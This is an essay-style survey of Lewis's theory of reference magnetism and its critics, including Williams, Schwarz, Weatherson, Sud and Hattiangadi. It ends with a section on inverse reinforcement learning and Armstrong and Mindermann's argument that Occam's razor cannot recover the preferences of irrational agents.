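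The same sort of tie arises in Kripke's puzzle about whether Karl is adding or quadding. Lewis defends what he calls the naive solution: when the numbers get big, someone who adds goes on in the same way as before, while someone who quadds starts doing something different. This solution needs a theory on which instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, and degrees of naturalness provide one. Call a pair of numbers small if neither exceeds Kripke's bound. The result of quadding two numbers is z if (the pair is small and z is their sum) or (the pair is not small and z is 5). This has the same form as the definition of grue, and Lewis remarks that quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Adding is the default, so Karl can be adding even though Kripke's skeptic finds nothing in his behavior or brain that shows it.

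Naturalness does much less to rule out Quine's alternative translation of "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". Defining that phrase in terms of "rabbit" only requires adding that something is a part of a rabbit and still attached to it, which is very little compared with the definition of a rabbit. Lewis says that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all. He doesn't mention that a translator who prefers the parts must also reinterpret the speaker's words for "same" and "one", so that all the parts of one animal count as one gavagai, and that each of these changes adds to the total complexity. If the two interpretations fit use equally well, then on Williams's scoring a difference of a single connective settles what the word refers to. It is hard to believe that reference depends on so little, and Lewis says only that a sensible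 realist won't demand perfect determinacy.

### Simplicity in grammar and in the laws of nature

Williams argues that the preference for natural properties follows from what Lewis says about simplicity elsewhere, particularly in his account of the laws of nature. This would give Lewis a reason for the preference that doesn't depend on the need to answer Putnam.

For Lewis, the laws of nature are the regularities in the true theory of the world that best combines simplicity with information. But we can make any theory look simple by introducing a predicate "F" that applies to everything in the worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. "Everything is F" then rules out the same possibilities as the original theory. If we allowed such predicates, the best theory could include every truth and still be simple, so every regularity would be a law, even if it held only by accident.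 Lewis therefore requires the axioms of the theories being compared to use only predicates for perfectly natural properties.

Lewis appealed to simplicity in his account of language before he believed in natural properties. In 1975, he held that a word's meaning depends on which grammar is best by our usual standards, although he doubted that anything objective settles which grammar is right.

Williams combines the 1975 view with the remedy from the account of laws. We write each grammar in the canonical language, with one axiom for each word. The axiom for "grue" must contain a definition of grue, so its length is grue's degree of naturalness plus a fixed amount for the rest of the axiom. The lengths of all the axioms add up to the eligibility score plus a constant. The simplest grammar is therefore also the most eligible, and we don't need a separate rule in favor of natural meanings.

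According to Williams, this also explains why linguists are right to prefer simple theories, because a word's meaning just is whatever the best theory says it is. This explanation is less convincing, because linguists write their theories in English with some mathematics, and a grammar that is simple in those terms could be very complicated in the language of fundamental physics.

### Words or thoughts

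Williams's scoring applies to the meanings of words, while Lewis's reply to Kripke is about what Karl intends, and the exchange of possible worlds was about what Karl believes and wants. Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis thought that naturalness also helps to fix the meanings of words directly.

Many readers of Lewis take him to hold that a predicate means the most natural property that is more or less consistent with how people use it. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, calls this the orthodox interpretation and finds it in work by Theodore Sider, Stalnaker and Williams, and in an earlier paper of his own. It has good support in Lewis's texts. In 1983 Lewis writes that reference in part "consists in eligibility of the referent", and his 1984 paper describes a trade-off between eligibility and making total theory true.

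Schwarz argues in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006) and *Against magnetism* (2014) that these passages don't give Lewis's own view. Lewis says in both of his papers that he is discussing the problem on Putnam's terms. In the 1983 paper, after complaining that Putnam leaves out "the language of the pub", he turns from language to thought, and he doesn't assign referents to words in that discussion.

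Schwarz also points out that global descriptivism, with or without naturalness, fits badly with the rest of Lewis's work. Imagine a community with only three sentences, for rain, snow and sunshine. On Lewis's theory of convention, the sentences get their meanings from when people try to utter them. Global descriptivism has almost nothing from which to determine those meanings, because the community's total theory at any time might be "It's snowing." Lewis published his theory of convention in 1969, and his 1986 summary of his philosophy of language doesn't mention naturalness. Schwarz finds it incredible that he dropped the theory around 1984, without telling anyone, and then took it up again. It is easier to believe that he was strengthening somebody else's position, as he often did; he even criticized one of his own theories in a paper published under the pseudonym Bruce LeCatt.

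Another objection is that naturalness could give words meanings that nobody knows about. In Schwarz's example, people introduce the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Being a member of the administration is much more natural than satisfying the either-or condition, so "poiu" might mean only "member of the Bush administration", even though every speaker also applies it to 7. This can't happen if meaning depends on what speakers intend and expect of one another, as Lewis usually says. A defender of the orthodox interpretation could reply that use would outweigh naturalness here, as it does with "grue", but without an exchange rate between the two, we can't be sure that it would.

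Schwarz allows naturalness an indirect and a direct role in language. The indirect role is through what people want. Someone who orders mushroom soup might want soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. If naturalness helps to exclude this desire, it also helps to settle what people expect of one another when they say "I'd like a mushroom soup", and so what the sentence means. Schwarz suspects, however, that ordinary assumptions about what people want would exclude the kangaroo anyway. The direct role is in Lewis's 1992 paper *Meaning without Use*, which deals with sentences too long and complicated for anyone to utter. Their meanings come from the most natural extension of the rules that cover the sentences people do use. Naturalness here acts on rules of grammar, not on what words refer to.

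Weatherson agrees with Schwarz that naturalness affects what words mean only by affecting what people think, but he considers it more important than Schwarz does. On his account, naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, and charity requires us to attribute reasonable beliefs to people where we can. Those beliefs determine which language people are speaking. The emeralds Karl has seen make it reasonable for him to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. So if "All emeralds are green" meant that they are all grue, he would be saying something he had no good reason to believe.

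If this is right, counting connectives may measure the wrong thing. Weatherson separates two kinds of naturalness that Lewis never distinguished: one matters in metaphysics, where it accounts for objective resemblance and simple laws, and the other makes it reasonable to extend a pattern to new cases. Colors are poor candidates for the first kind, but we readily extend patterns in them. Being an electron is an excellent candidate, but someone who didn't know this would have no special reason to extend patterns in electrons. In *Epistemological Naturalness*, Drobňák (2017) contrasts the standard reading, which measures naturalness by the length of a definition, with Weatherson's, which measures it by how much evidence we need to form a belief.

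Weatherson also doubts that we can describe use without relying on naturalness. When O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", Daniels walks to the fridge. If we describe only the sounds and movements, we leave out more than naturalness can supply. If we include what Daniels comes to believe, we have already relied on naturalness to interpret him. Weatherson still thinks that "use plus naturalness" is a good rule of thumb for studying a word like "green" when we already understand most of the language, but Drobňák argues that the rule is of no use even then.

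In *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019) argue that Lewis meant what he said in 1984. According to the summary in *Lewis on magnetism*, they argue that his theory of convention explained only the truth conditions of whole sentences and that he needed something else to explain what words refer to. They also cite his letters as decisive evidence. In one from 2001, he writes that fairly determinate content of thought or language "requires reference magnetism".

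Schwarz replies that the letters are compatible with his reading, since he agrees that naturalness affects language by way of thought. One letter supports him, because in it Lewis wrote in 1988 that he wasn't sure how much further he could go while following Putnam in ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language. The University of Manchester (2017) summarizes another letter, about the philosopher Barry Taylor, in which Lewis judges his dispute with Putnam to be a draw because neither side can defend its position without arguing in a circle. The summary says that Lewis believed in natural properties as reference magnets, but it doesn't quote him on whether they act on words directly.

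Schwarz also objects that the 1984 theory is not only about words. Putnam claimed that an ideal theory can't be false, and Lewis introduced naturalness so that some of its sentences could be false. If convention had already fixed the truth conditions of every sentence, naturalness could not have made a difference to whether any were false. Schwarz grants that a more modest view is consistent, on which convention fixes what sentences mean and naturalness determines which of the remaining interpretations of words is correct, but he sees no reason to hold it or to think that Lewis did.

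But one reason to hold the modest view is that Convention leaves open whether "Nana" names a cat or a mat, because permuting what words refer to can preserve the truth conditions of every sentence. The view also fits the evidence that Schwarz considers the strongest against him. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride don't mention this evidence. In 1993 Lewis discussed the many overlapping lumps of matter around any cat, all of which seem to deserve the name "cat". He wrote in a footnote that some things are by nature more eligible than others "to be referents or objects of thought" and that the more eligible wins by default. He wasn't working on Putnam's terms there, and he cited his 1984 paper in support. So he probably came to think that naturalness can break ties between the referents of words. There is much less evidence that he accepted "use plus naturalness" as a complete theory of meaning.

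Even on the modest view, convention depends on beliefs and desires, so naturalness has to play its main role in fixing what people believe and want. Williams's scoring method is hard to apply to thoughts, because Karl's may contain no predicates whose scores we could add up. Schwarz observes that Lewis says very little about how the naturalness of properties is supposed to constrain C and V.

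## Objections to naturalness, and what could replace it

Lewis's measure of naturalness assumes that the things people ordinarily think and talk about have definitions in the language of fundamental physics. Nobody has written such a definition for a shoe, for example, and some critics think the theory fails for this reason. Others would reject the preference for natural properties even if we had all the definitions.

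### Defining a shoe

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, gives a simplified example of a definition that physics can supply. A hydrogen atom consists of an electron and a proton, and the electron orbits the proton. Written as a formula, this definition has two connectives. To define a water molecule, we use the definition of hydrogen twice and add oxygen and the chemical bonds. To define "wooden", we describe all the atoms and molecules that make up wood. Drobňák assumes that we could in principle define any property this way. But Williams says he has no clue what a microphysical definition of "shoes and string and sealing wax" would be.

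If "shoe" has no definition in fundamental terms, Lewis has a problem. Pruss (2014) remarks in *Reference magnetism and anti-reductionism* that anything we can't express in fundamental terms would be infinitely unnatural, and presumably nobody could refer to it. But Karl does refer to shoes when he asks for his.

Lewis thinks that the physical facts settle which things are shoes, so we could try to define "shoe" by listing every arrangement of particles that would make something a shoe. But the list may never end, and we can't rank properties with infinitely long definitions by counting connectives. For example, the property of being either a shoe first observed before 2100 or a sandal not first observed before then would also have an infinitely long definition. It would therefore tie with being a shoe, although it is obviously less natural.

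Lewis's defenders can show that a permuted interpretation is longer than the ordinary one without counting the symbols in either. Drobňák points out that the permuted interpretation consists of the ordinary one plus instructions for the permutation. If the ordinary interpretation takes n symbols, the permuted one takes n + x, which is larger for any finite n. We might extend this to infinite definitions by saying that one property is less natural than another if its definition contains the other's and adds something. But the comparison works only for rivals that we construct out of the ordinary interpretation.

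### Referring to numbers

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, describes a rival that we don't construct that way. His target is global descriptivism, with Karl's total theory made up of platitudes such as "Grass is green" and "Penguins cannot fly". He uses a method that the logician Leon Henkin invented for building a model out of sentences:

1. Collect all the platitudes and assume that they are consistent.
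2. Keep adding sentences, without contradiction, until the theory answers every question that the language can express and provides a named example whenever it says that something has a certain property.
3. Sort the names into groups, with two names in the same group if the theory says that they name the same thing.
4. Count a predicate as true of a group if the theory applies the predicate to the names in it.
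5. Replace each name with a number.

Suppose Nana the cat is also called "Puss", and the mat is called "Matty". If we number these names 1, 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 form one group, because both names belong to the cat, and 3 forms another. We can interpret "cat" as true of the first group and "is on" as relating the first group to the second, so that "Nana is on Matty" is a true statement about groups of numbers. If this were the correct interpretation, Drobňák says, a woman talking about her brother's broken arm would be making a complicated mathematical claim.

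Putnam also built a model out of numbers, but he then paired the numbers with things in the world. The resulting sets would usually be jumbles of things that take very long definitions to pick out. Williams skips the pairing and keeps the numbers themselves. A finite arithmetical description covers the whole construction, so the interpretation has a finite score, and that score doesn't seem to depend on what cats are made of.

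The score of the ordinary interpretation does depend on this. Imagine a series of worlds that are exactly like ours from quarks upward. In the first, quarks consist of smaller particles; in the second, those consist of still smaller ones, and so on. People in all these worlds accept the same platitudes. But each extra layer puts the fundamental properties further from cats, so the definition of a cat gets longer. Suppose that the ordinary interpretation has a million connectives in our world and that each extra layer doubles the number, while the arithmetical interpretation always has five million. With three extra layers, the ordinary interpretation has eight million and loses. Williams calls worlds like this Pythagorean. The people in them live just as we do, but all their words refer to numbers. Nobody knows the real totals, so our own world might be Pythagorean.

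Drobňák replies that Williams has shown only that the arithmetical interpretation would fit the platitudes whatever the physics, not that its naturalness is independent of physics. If the interpretation had no connection with fundamental properties, it would have no degree of naturalness and couldn't enter the comparison. Williams could say that some mathematical properties are fundamental too. Drobňák answers that we would then be comparing the number of connectives in definitions written in two different languages, and nobody has a rule for converting between them. The remaining option is to define numbers in physical terms, through their role in a theory that also mentions physical things. Each number's definition would then include the definitions of many other things, so the arithmetical interpretation would probably have a longer definition than its rival.

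The point about units is not very convincing. A single canonical language could have predicates for both charge and numbers, and it may need both, since physics describes charges with numbers. We would then count every connective in the same language. Williams says in a footnote, which Drobňák quotes, that he needs only some finite specification of the mathematical vocabulary that stays the same from world to world.

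A better reply for Lewis is that an interpretation should do more than make the platitudes true. On his theory of convention, "It's raining" has to be true in exactly the worlds where it is raining. An arithmetical interpretation can meet this condition only by assigning the words different numbers in worlds where it is raining and worlds where it isn't. Specifying that assignment requires a definition of rain, so the interpretation is no longer independent of physics. Pythagorean worlds are therefore a serious problem for global descriptivism, but much less of one for a theory that fixes the truth conditions of sentences first.

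### Something, or nearly something

The interpretations so far change what names and predicates stand for, but we could instead change what the logical words mean. Suppose "real number" keeps its ordinary meaning but Karl's "everything" ranges over only a countable part of the world. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem lets us choose that part so that his sentences keep their truth values. Every predicate is as natural as before, so a preference for natural predicates doesn't rule out this interpretation. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud credits this example to Williams and proves two further results of the same kind.

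The first result assumes that our language can't express every proposition. This is plausible, because a language without the word "knows" or anything like it presumably can't express the proposition that Karl knows that grass is green, and our language could have similar gaps compared with a richer one. Let Q be a proposition that we can't express. We can describe a peculiar property that a thing has just in case Q is true, whatever the thing is like.

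In Sud's system, the meaning of "something" is a function that takes a property and yields the proposition that something has that property. Sud defines a twisted "something" that works the same way for every property except the peculiar one, for which it yields an arbitrary proposition, such as that monkeys fly. No predicate of our language expresses the peculiar property, because if one did, we could use it to express Q. Therefore, every sentence has the same truth conditions on both interpretations, and every predicate has the same meaning.

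A skeptic might say that this hardly matters, because if the meaning of a logical word is just its role in inference, both versions of "something" support the same inferences and so mean the same. Sud considers it ad hoc to say this about "something" and not about "cat", and his second result avoids the issue by also changing a predicate.

The second result uses a predicate that couldn't be true of anything. Some philosophers think "unicorn" is such a predicate. Sud reassigns it to a perfectly natural property that nothing in our world has or could have had. His example is the property of being a shuark, an imagined kind of particle that doesn't exist here and has properties our physics has no words for. "Nana is a unicorn" is still necessarily false, because Nana could not have been a shuark. "Something is a unicorn" would become true in worlds with shuarks, but Sud prevents this by adjusting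 the meanings of "something", "not" and "or" so that sentences are evaluated as if nothing could have the new property. Again, every sentence keeps its truth conditions, but "unicorn" now refers to a property of particles that is at least as natural as the one it replaces.

Sud concludes that anyone who relies on natural predicates to answer Putnam should also accept that some meanings for logical words are more natural than others. Sider holds this view, and it combines easily with Williams's scoring. If the canonical language already contains "every" and "not", the ordinary "something" has a very short definition, while the twisted one needs an extra clause for the exception. Lewis can therefore exclude Sud's interpretations. But while he says the perfectly natural properties are special because they are fundamental, he has no similar account of why "every" and "not" belong in the canonical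 language. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, finds it strange that the things that attract reference should have nothing in common.

### A pull that never wins

Another critic might accept Lewis's natural properties but deny that their naturalness makes words more likely to refer to them. This critic would first look for a case where a word refers to a more natural candidate even though another fits its use better. In *Twentieth Excursus*, his essay on reference magnets, Chalmers discusses the word "Europe". Europe has a very ragged outline, and a rectangle in roughly the same place would be much easier to define. But it would be absurd to say that "Europe" refers to the rectangle and that we are all wrong about where Europe ends.

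In the scoring that allowed "grue" to mean grue, a connective counted as much as a false sentence. But if the ragged outline takes 50,000 more connectives than the rectangle, and the rectangle makes only 500 of Karl's sentences false, a connective must count for less than 500 / 50,000 = 0.01 of a false sentence to keep "Europe" from referring to the rectangle. Now suppose that Karl has a word for an equally ragged vegetable patch, and only five of his sentences depend on its exact outline. A connective must then count for less than 0.0001 of a false sentence. We can always think of a more ragged patch that Karl says less about, so any positive value is too high. The simplest explanation is that connectives count for nothing and natural properties don't attract reference.

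The best candidates for cases where naturalness really conflicts with what people say come from the history of science. People once believed that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer. We could interpret "simultaneous" in some devious way that makes this belief true. Williams observes that we prefer to say they were talking about simultaneity and were wrong about it, so in this case naturalness does seem to outweigh what people said.

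Chalmers has a different explanation for such cases. Speakers who learn that some yellow stuff is the element gold and some is iron pyrites judge that only the first is gold. He suggests they do so because being a natural kind is part of what they mean by "gold". This would also explain why naturalness matters so much for "mass", less for "weight" and hardly at all for "Canberra". If he is right, naturalness affects reference because speakers care about it, and it never overrules what they would say once they knew the facts.

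This is a good reason to doubt that naturalness competes with use. But Lewis can retreat to the position that use always comes first and naturalness only breaks ties. The argument about ragged outlines doesn't affect this position, because in a tie there is nothing for naturalness to outweigh. The cases that most need a solution, such as the permuted words and Karl's perverse thoughts in the café, are ties. Chalmers agrees that something besides speakers' own theories must help to fix reference, since otherwise the word "natural" would be as open to reinterpretation as any other. He points out that if naturalness fixed the referent of just that one word, speakers' theories could fix the referents of the others. He finds this pleasing but odd, and would rather look for a different constraint.

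### Why not some other list?

Even if naturalness only breaks ties between interpretations, that role needs some justification. Suppose we call properties such as grue and bleen "shmatural", where shmatural properties correspond to the natural ones as grue corresponds to green. We can then define "shmeference", which is like reference except that it favors shmatural properties instead of natural ones. Lewis can say that reference favors natural properties by its nature, but shmeference equally favors shmatural ones by its nature. We might then wonder why we should care about reference rather than shmeference.

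Shamik Dasgupta raised a general version of this problem in 2018, which Sider explains and tries to answer in *Dasgupta's Detonation* (2022). According to Dasgupta, people who believe in natural properties also believe that we ought to use them in our theories, and that this is an objective matter, not just a result of human habits or biology. They therefore have to explain what makes natural properties valuable, and calling them "natural" isn't enough.

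We could answer that shmeference is irrelevant, because we asked what Karl refers to. Sider thinks everyone has to say something like this eventually, but that it is too early to say it here. He compares this answer to P. F. Strawson's defense of induction, on which induction is reasonable because that is part of what "reasonable" means. The members of another society might become surer, with every black raven they see, that the next one won't be black. They could defend their method in the same way, by appealing to what they mean by "reasonable".

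Sider's own answer relies on an account of objectivity, on which a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value would change under another meaning that could do the same job and is at least as natural. Suppose that English speakers use "martini" for any cocktail in a V-shaped glass, so that an appletini is a martini. Whether an appletini is a martini still isn't an objective matter, because we could have used the word more strictly for the same purposes, and neither meaning is more natural than the other. Now suppose that there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant all lithium except that atom, but the sentence is no less objective for that, because the alternative meaning is so unnatural.

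He then applies this to the claim that scientists ought to look for simple laws about natural properties. We could give "ought" a meaning that makes the claim false by replacing natural properties with shmatural ones throughout the definition of "ought". But that meaning would be much less natural than the actual one, so it doesn't threaten the objectivity of the claim.

Dasgupta could object that Sider is using naturalness to defend naturalness, and that if we judged the two meanings by how shmatural they are, we would favor the other one. Sider accepts this. He wants to show that believers in natural properties can consistently go on believing in them, and he doesn't expect to convert anyone else. Lewis was in much the same position when he admitted he couldn't win the Challenger's game against Putnam.

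Williams (2010) tests Lewis's theory more directly by imagining two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy accepts the theory as it is. Cate changes only its canonical language, replacing every natural property with its counterpart under some permutation. The same reasoning that leads Sandy to say "Nana" names a cat then leads Cate to say it names a mat. Williams describes a "flat-footed" reply to people who ask why natural properties attract reference. It says that we should judge a theory by its results, and that Sandy's theory gives the right results while Cate's doesn't.

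This still does not explain why the meanings of the ancient Romans' words should depend on quantities such as charge and charm, which no Roman had heard of. But it may be all Lewis needs. He wants to know what it takes for Karl to believe something, and we can check his answer because we already know a good deal about what people believe. We have no such check on which properties Karl *ought* to care about when he generalizes from his evidence. The flat-footed reply is therefore much weaker as a defense of the limits on inductive bias, where Lewis needs natural properties most.

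### From ranking properties to ranking interpretations

Even if we had an objective ranking of properties and a good reason to use it, we would still have to turn it into a ranking of interpretations. In Williams's example, we can rank three interpretations separately for each of the words "rock", "tree" and "human", according to the property each interpretation assigns to the word. If we then compare the interpretations in pairs and prefer whichever ranks higher for most of the words, the preferences form a cycle and no interpretation wins. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered that elections can have the same problem.

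Majority voting is only one method, but a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow suggests that the others have problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions on a method for combining rankings. Applied to words, they are:

- The method works for any rankings that the words might provide.
- If every word ranks one interpretation above another, so does the overall ranking.
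- No single word's preferences always prevail.
- The overall ranking of two interpretations depends only on how the words rank those two.

Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no method meets all four conditions. Williams suggested in a footnote that the theorem might apply to naturalness, though he wasn't sure it made sense to impose the first and last conditions. He later added that Hansen and Morreau had followed up the suggestion and argued that a version of the theorem does cause problems here.

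Lewis's own measure avoids these problems because it assigns numbers that can be added, and all of them count connectives in the same language. So the theorem is a problem mainly for philosophers who want to keep the ranking but give up the definitions.

Hattiangadi (2020), in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, raises a more serious difficulty, in which the voters are Lewis's constraints. She uses it to challenge his argument that the physical facts settle the facts about meaning. Suppose that the constraints rank three interpretations of Karl as follows:

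| | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity | X | Y | Z |
| Rationalization | Y | Z | X |
| Naturalness | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Even if we could measure how unreasonable Karl's beliefs are and how long the definitions are, it would not help much, because we would have no common unit for the two and no obvious way to decide how many connectives should count as much as one unreasonable belief.

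If we follow Elliott and don't count Charity and Rationalization as separate voters, we have two voters, fit and humanity. Arrow's theorem still applies, but it is now easier to see that Lewis should reject the condition that rules out a dictator. In 1983 he used the principles of humanity to choose among interpretations that fit equally well. Fit therefore always prevails when the two disagree, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. Dictators are objectionable in politics because the other voters are people with interests of their own, but principles of interpretation have no such interests.

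This solution has a drawback for Lewis, because he wanted to allow compromises. The compulsive thief's behavior, words and circumstances point to different desires, and it would be strange if a tiny improvement in fit could justify attributing any amount of wickedness or folly to someone. If we allow such compromises without fixing how much each consideration counts against the others, several interpretations will often be acceptable. Lewis had already accepted this kind of indeterminacy in 1974, but Hattiangadi's problem suggests that there may be much more of it than he expected.

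### Three other ways to measure eligibility

Williams considers three ways to change the measure and keep the rest of the theory. The first is to find perfectly natural properties above the level of physics. Geology, biology and ecology also discover laws, causes and real similarities, so perhaps being a cat is as fundamental as having a charge. The definition of "cat" would then be very short, however many layers there were beneath quarks. But we would still need to define shoes and most of what everyday verbs describe. It is also hard to know where to stop. If biology has its own fundamental properties, psychology may have them too, and belief or even reference might be among them. The project was meant to explain belief in terms of something else, and if belief were fundamental it would need no such explanation. Many of Lewis's followers also think that fundamental properties can vary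 independently of one another. If being a cat were fundamental, there could then be an exact physical copy of Nana that wasn't a cat.

We could instead treat "more natural than" as basic. We would then start from judgments we are fairly sure of, such as that green is more natural than grue. This approach also allows that physics may have no bottom level, and that there may always be more natural properties to find. But without definitions we have no numbers to add up, and the voting cycle returns. We could say that degrees of naturalness are basic as well, and that they come with a common unit and a zero, but that is a lot of structure to accept without explanation. Lewis also uses perfectly natural properties elsewhere, for instance to define exact duplication, and a comparison alone may not be enough for that.

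The third proposal gives up naturalness and measures definitions in a language closer to our own concepts, such as English. "Shoe" then needs no definition. Since linguists write in English, this would also explain why theories that seem simple to them are a good guide to meaning. *Lewis on magnetism* similarly asks why the meanings of words should be objectively natural rather than easy for linguists to work with.

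Williams raises several difficulties for this proposal:

- English contains words such as "refers", so we would be explaining reference partly in terms of itself.
- If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call "green", the word should have a slightly different meaning. But "green" is the shorter definition, so the theory may say that "vert" means green.
- We could use "that" to pick out a permuted counterpart of green, which would then have a one-word definition.
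- Creatures in a very alien environment could surely refer to the things around them, even if English has no words for any of those things.
- The theory no longer predicts that Newton was talking about rest mass. It says only that "mass" refers to mass.

It is also unclear why English should have this role rather than Mandarin. Williams thinks an arbitrary choice might be acceptable if reference matters only for its effect on the truth conditions of sentences. If "Nana is on the mat" is true in the right worlds, we may not need a deep explanation of why "Nana" names the cat. But this doesn't help with thought, because our own concepts need interpreting too.

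Williams also suggests that words might inherit their meanings from thoughts. Suppose Karl's belief that a certain square is red has the square and redness as parts, and isn't just a set of worlds. There could then be a convention of saying "That square is red" only when one has a belief with those parts, which would rule out nearly all permuted interpretations of the words. But we would have to explain how beliefs get their parts, and establish whether people had beliefs as complicated as their sentences before they had the sentences.

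### Making Karl reasonable

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams defends a theory of thought in which naturalness is not basic. Sud notes that Williams rejects reference magnetism, although his theory mimics it in certain respects. On this theory, the correct interpretation of Karl is the one that makes him most substantively rational. People are structurally rational if their beliefs, desires and actions fit together, however bizarre those are. To be substantively rational, they must also believe what their evidence supports and care about things worth caring about.

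On the perverse interpretation, Karl orders soup in the café because he expects it to cause agony and wants it to, so the interpretation passes the structural test. It fails the substantive test because nothing he has seen supports the belief and nobody has good reason to want the agony. The theory also rules out the variant that naturalness did little to exclude, in which Karl has sensible beliefs about his soup but hopes they are wrong.

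The theory can also explain why Karl's thoughts are about green and not grue, much as Weatherson's reading of Lewis does, because it is more reasonable to expect green emeralds than grue ones. But here green wins because of its place in good reasoning, and we never have to define it in terms of quarks. (Williams gives a similar explanation of how moral concepts get their referents in Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*.)

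But Williams has to assume that there are facts about what is reasonable that don't depend on what anybody thinks. If they depended on our own standards, we would have to interpret ourselves before we could interpret Karl. A critic can also ask why it is reasonable to expect green emeralds and not grue ones. If the answer is that green is more natural, then naturalness still helps fix what people believe and mean, but indirectly, by helping to fix what is reasonable. Sider sketches an account of this kind, in which it is rational to start with a bias toward theories that are simple when stated in terms of natural properties. Williams may reply that the facts about good reasoning need no further explanation, but Lewis hoped to explain the mind without relying on unexplained facts of that kind.

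The theory might also make people out to be better than they are. Some people want to hurt strangers, and a good interpretation shouldn't treat them as trying to be kind and failing. Usually their behavior will rule this out, because someone who wanted to be kind would act differently when he saw the results. But behavior gives us no evidence about desires concerning things that a person will never observe.

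Hattiangadi (2021), in *Substantive Radical Interpretation and the Problem of Underdetermination*, discusses whether such a theory leaves too much open. The café example illustrates the problem. Suppose we keep the probabilities of the sensible interpretation but change the values of the ordinary and nasty soup worlds from 10 and −10 to 9 and −1. Soup is still worth (0.45 × 9 + 0.05 × −1) / 0.50 = 8, so the new interpretation fits too. Karl dislikes hidden agony on both interpretations, but much less on the second. If reason permits people to care about distant strangers to different degrees, both interpretations may make him equally reasonable. Both also use the same properties, so we can't use naturalness to choose between them either.

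## Using naturalness as a prior when learning what people want

Lewis asked what makes it true that Karl wants soup. Engineers who want a machine to help Karl have the more practical problem of getting it to find out what he wants, mostly from what he does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores the actions available in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to earn a high total. In the inverse problem, the machine infers the reward function from someone's behavior.

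*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust 2026) surveys this work and its older counterpart in economics. One motive for the work is that it is often unclear what reward function would get a robot to do a task such as scrambling an egg. The survey's largest example comes from Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

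A machine could also copy Karl, but it would copy his mistakes too. If it knew his reward function, it could pursue his aims better than he does.

### Planners and rewards

To learn what someone wants when he makes mistakes, we need to know how his aims lead to his actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward function into behavior a planner. Karl's planner contains all his good sense, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. His policy is what he would do in each possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit Karl if the planner turns that reward function into his policy.

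They suppose that the learner already knows Karl's whole policy and how his surroundings work. The learner is then in nearly the same position as Lewis's mighty knower, except that it can't look inside Karl. It can already predict everything he will do, so it would gain nothing by watching him longer.

Suppose Karl takes his umbrella when the forecast is for rain and leaves it at home when the forecast is for sun. He also leaves it when the forecast is for clouds, although it usually rains on those days and he comes home soaked. Here are five pairs that fit him, with what a machine would do if it served the reward function in each:

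| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What the machine would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | Picks what seems best, but underestimates clouds | Points for staying dry and for not carrying an umbrella needlessly | Hand him the umbrella on cloudy days |
| Perfectly rational | Always picks the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever Karl would do, 0 for anything else | Leave the umbrella at home on cloudy days, as Karl does |
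| Perfectly anti-rational | Always picks the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever Karl would do, 0 for anything else | The opposite of what Karl would do, every day |
| Indifferent | Follows Karl's policy, whatever the scores are | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Reversed | Like the sensible planner, but aims for low scores | Points for getting wet and for carrying an umbrella needlessly | Hide the umbrella when it rains |

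Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. All five pairs produce the same behavior, as do countless others. Any reward function fits Karl's behavior, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores the reward and follows his policy.

A cautious machine can't avoid the problem by hedging either. Suppose it has to choose between two actions on Karl's behalf, each worth something between −1 and 1 to him. The worst possible mistake leaves him 2 worse off than the other action would have. If the machine tosses a coin, the worst expected loss is 1, and no strategy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result. Whatever the machine does, its loss according to some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

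### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which tells us to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be:

1. Take the shortest program that produces a pair that fits Karl.
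2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces Karl's policy.
3. Add an instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the perfectly rational pair, it scores each action 1 if the policy selects it and 0 otherwise, and attaches the rule "pick the highest score".

The additions are short in any ordinary programming language. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and the additions take 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,050 bits.

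This doesn't yet rule out Occam's razor as a solution. If every extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, a difference of 50 bits is enormous, and the sensible pair would be by far the most probable if it were the simplest. So Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one. They argue that it is, because it has to record how far Karl falls short of his aims in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to include the size of each such effect. The degenerate pairs make Karl always perfect or always as bad as possible, so they need no such details. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so a particular sensible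 pair would contain information about whoever judged it sensible as well as about Karl.

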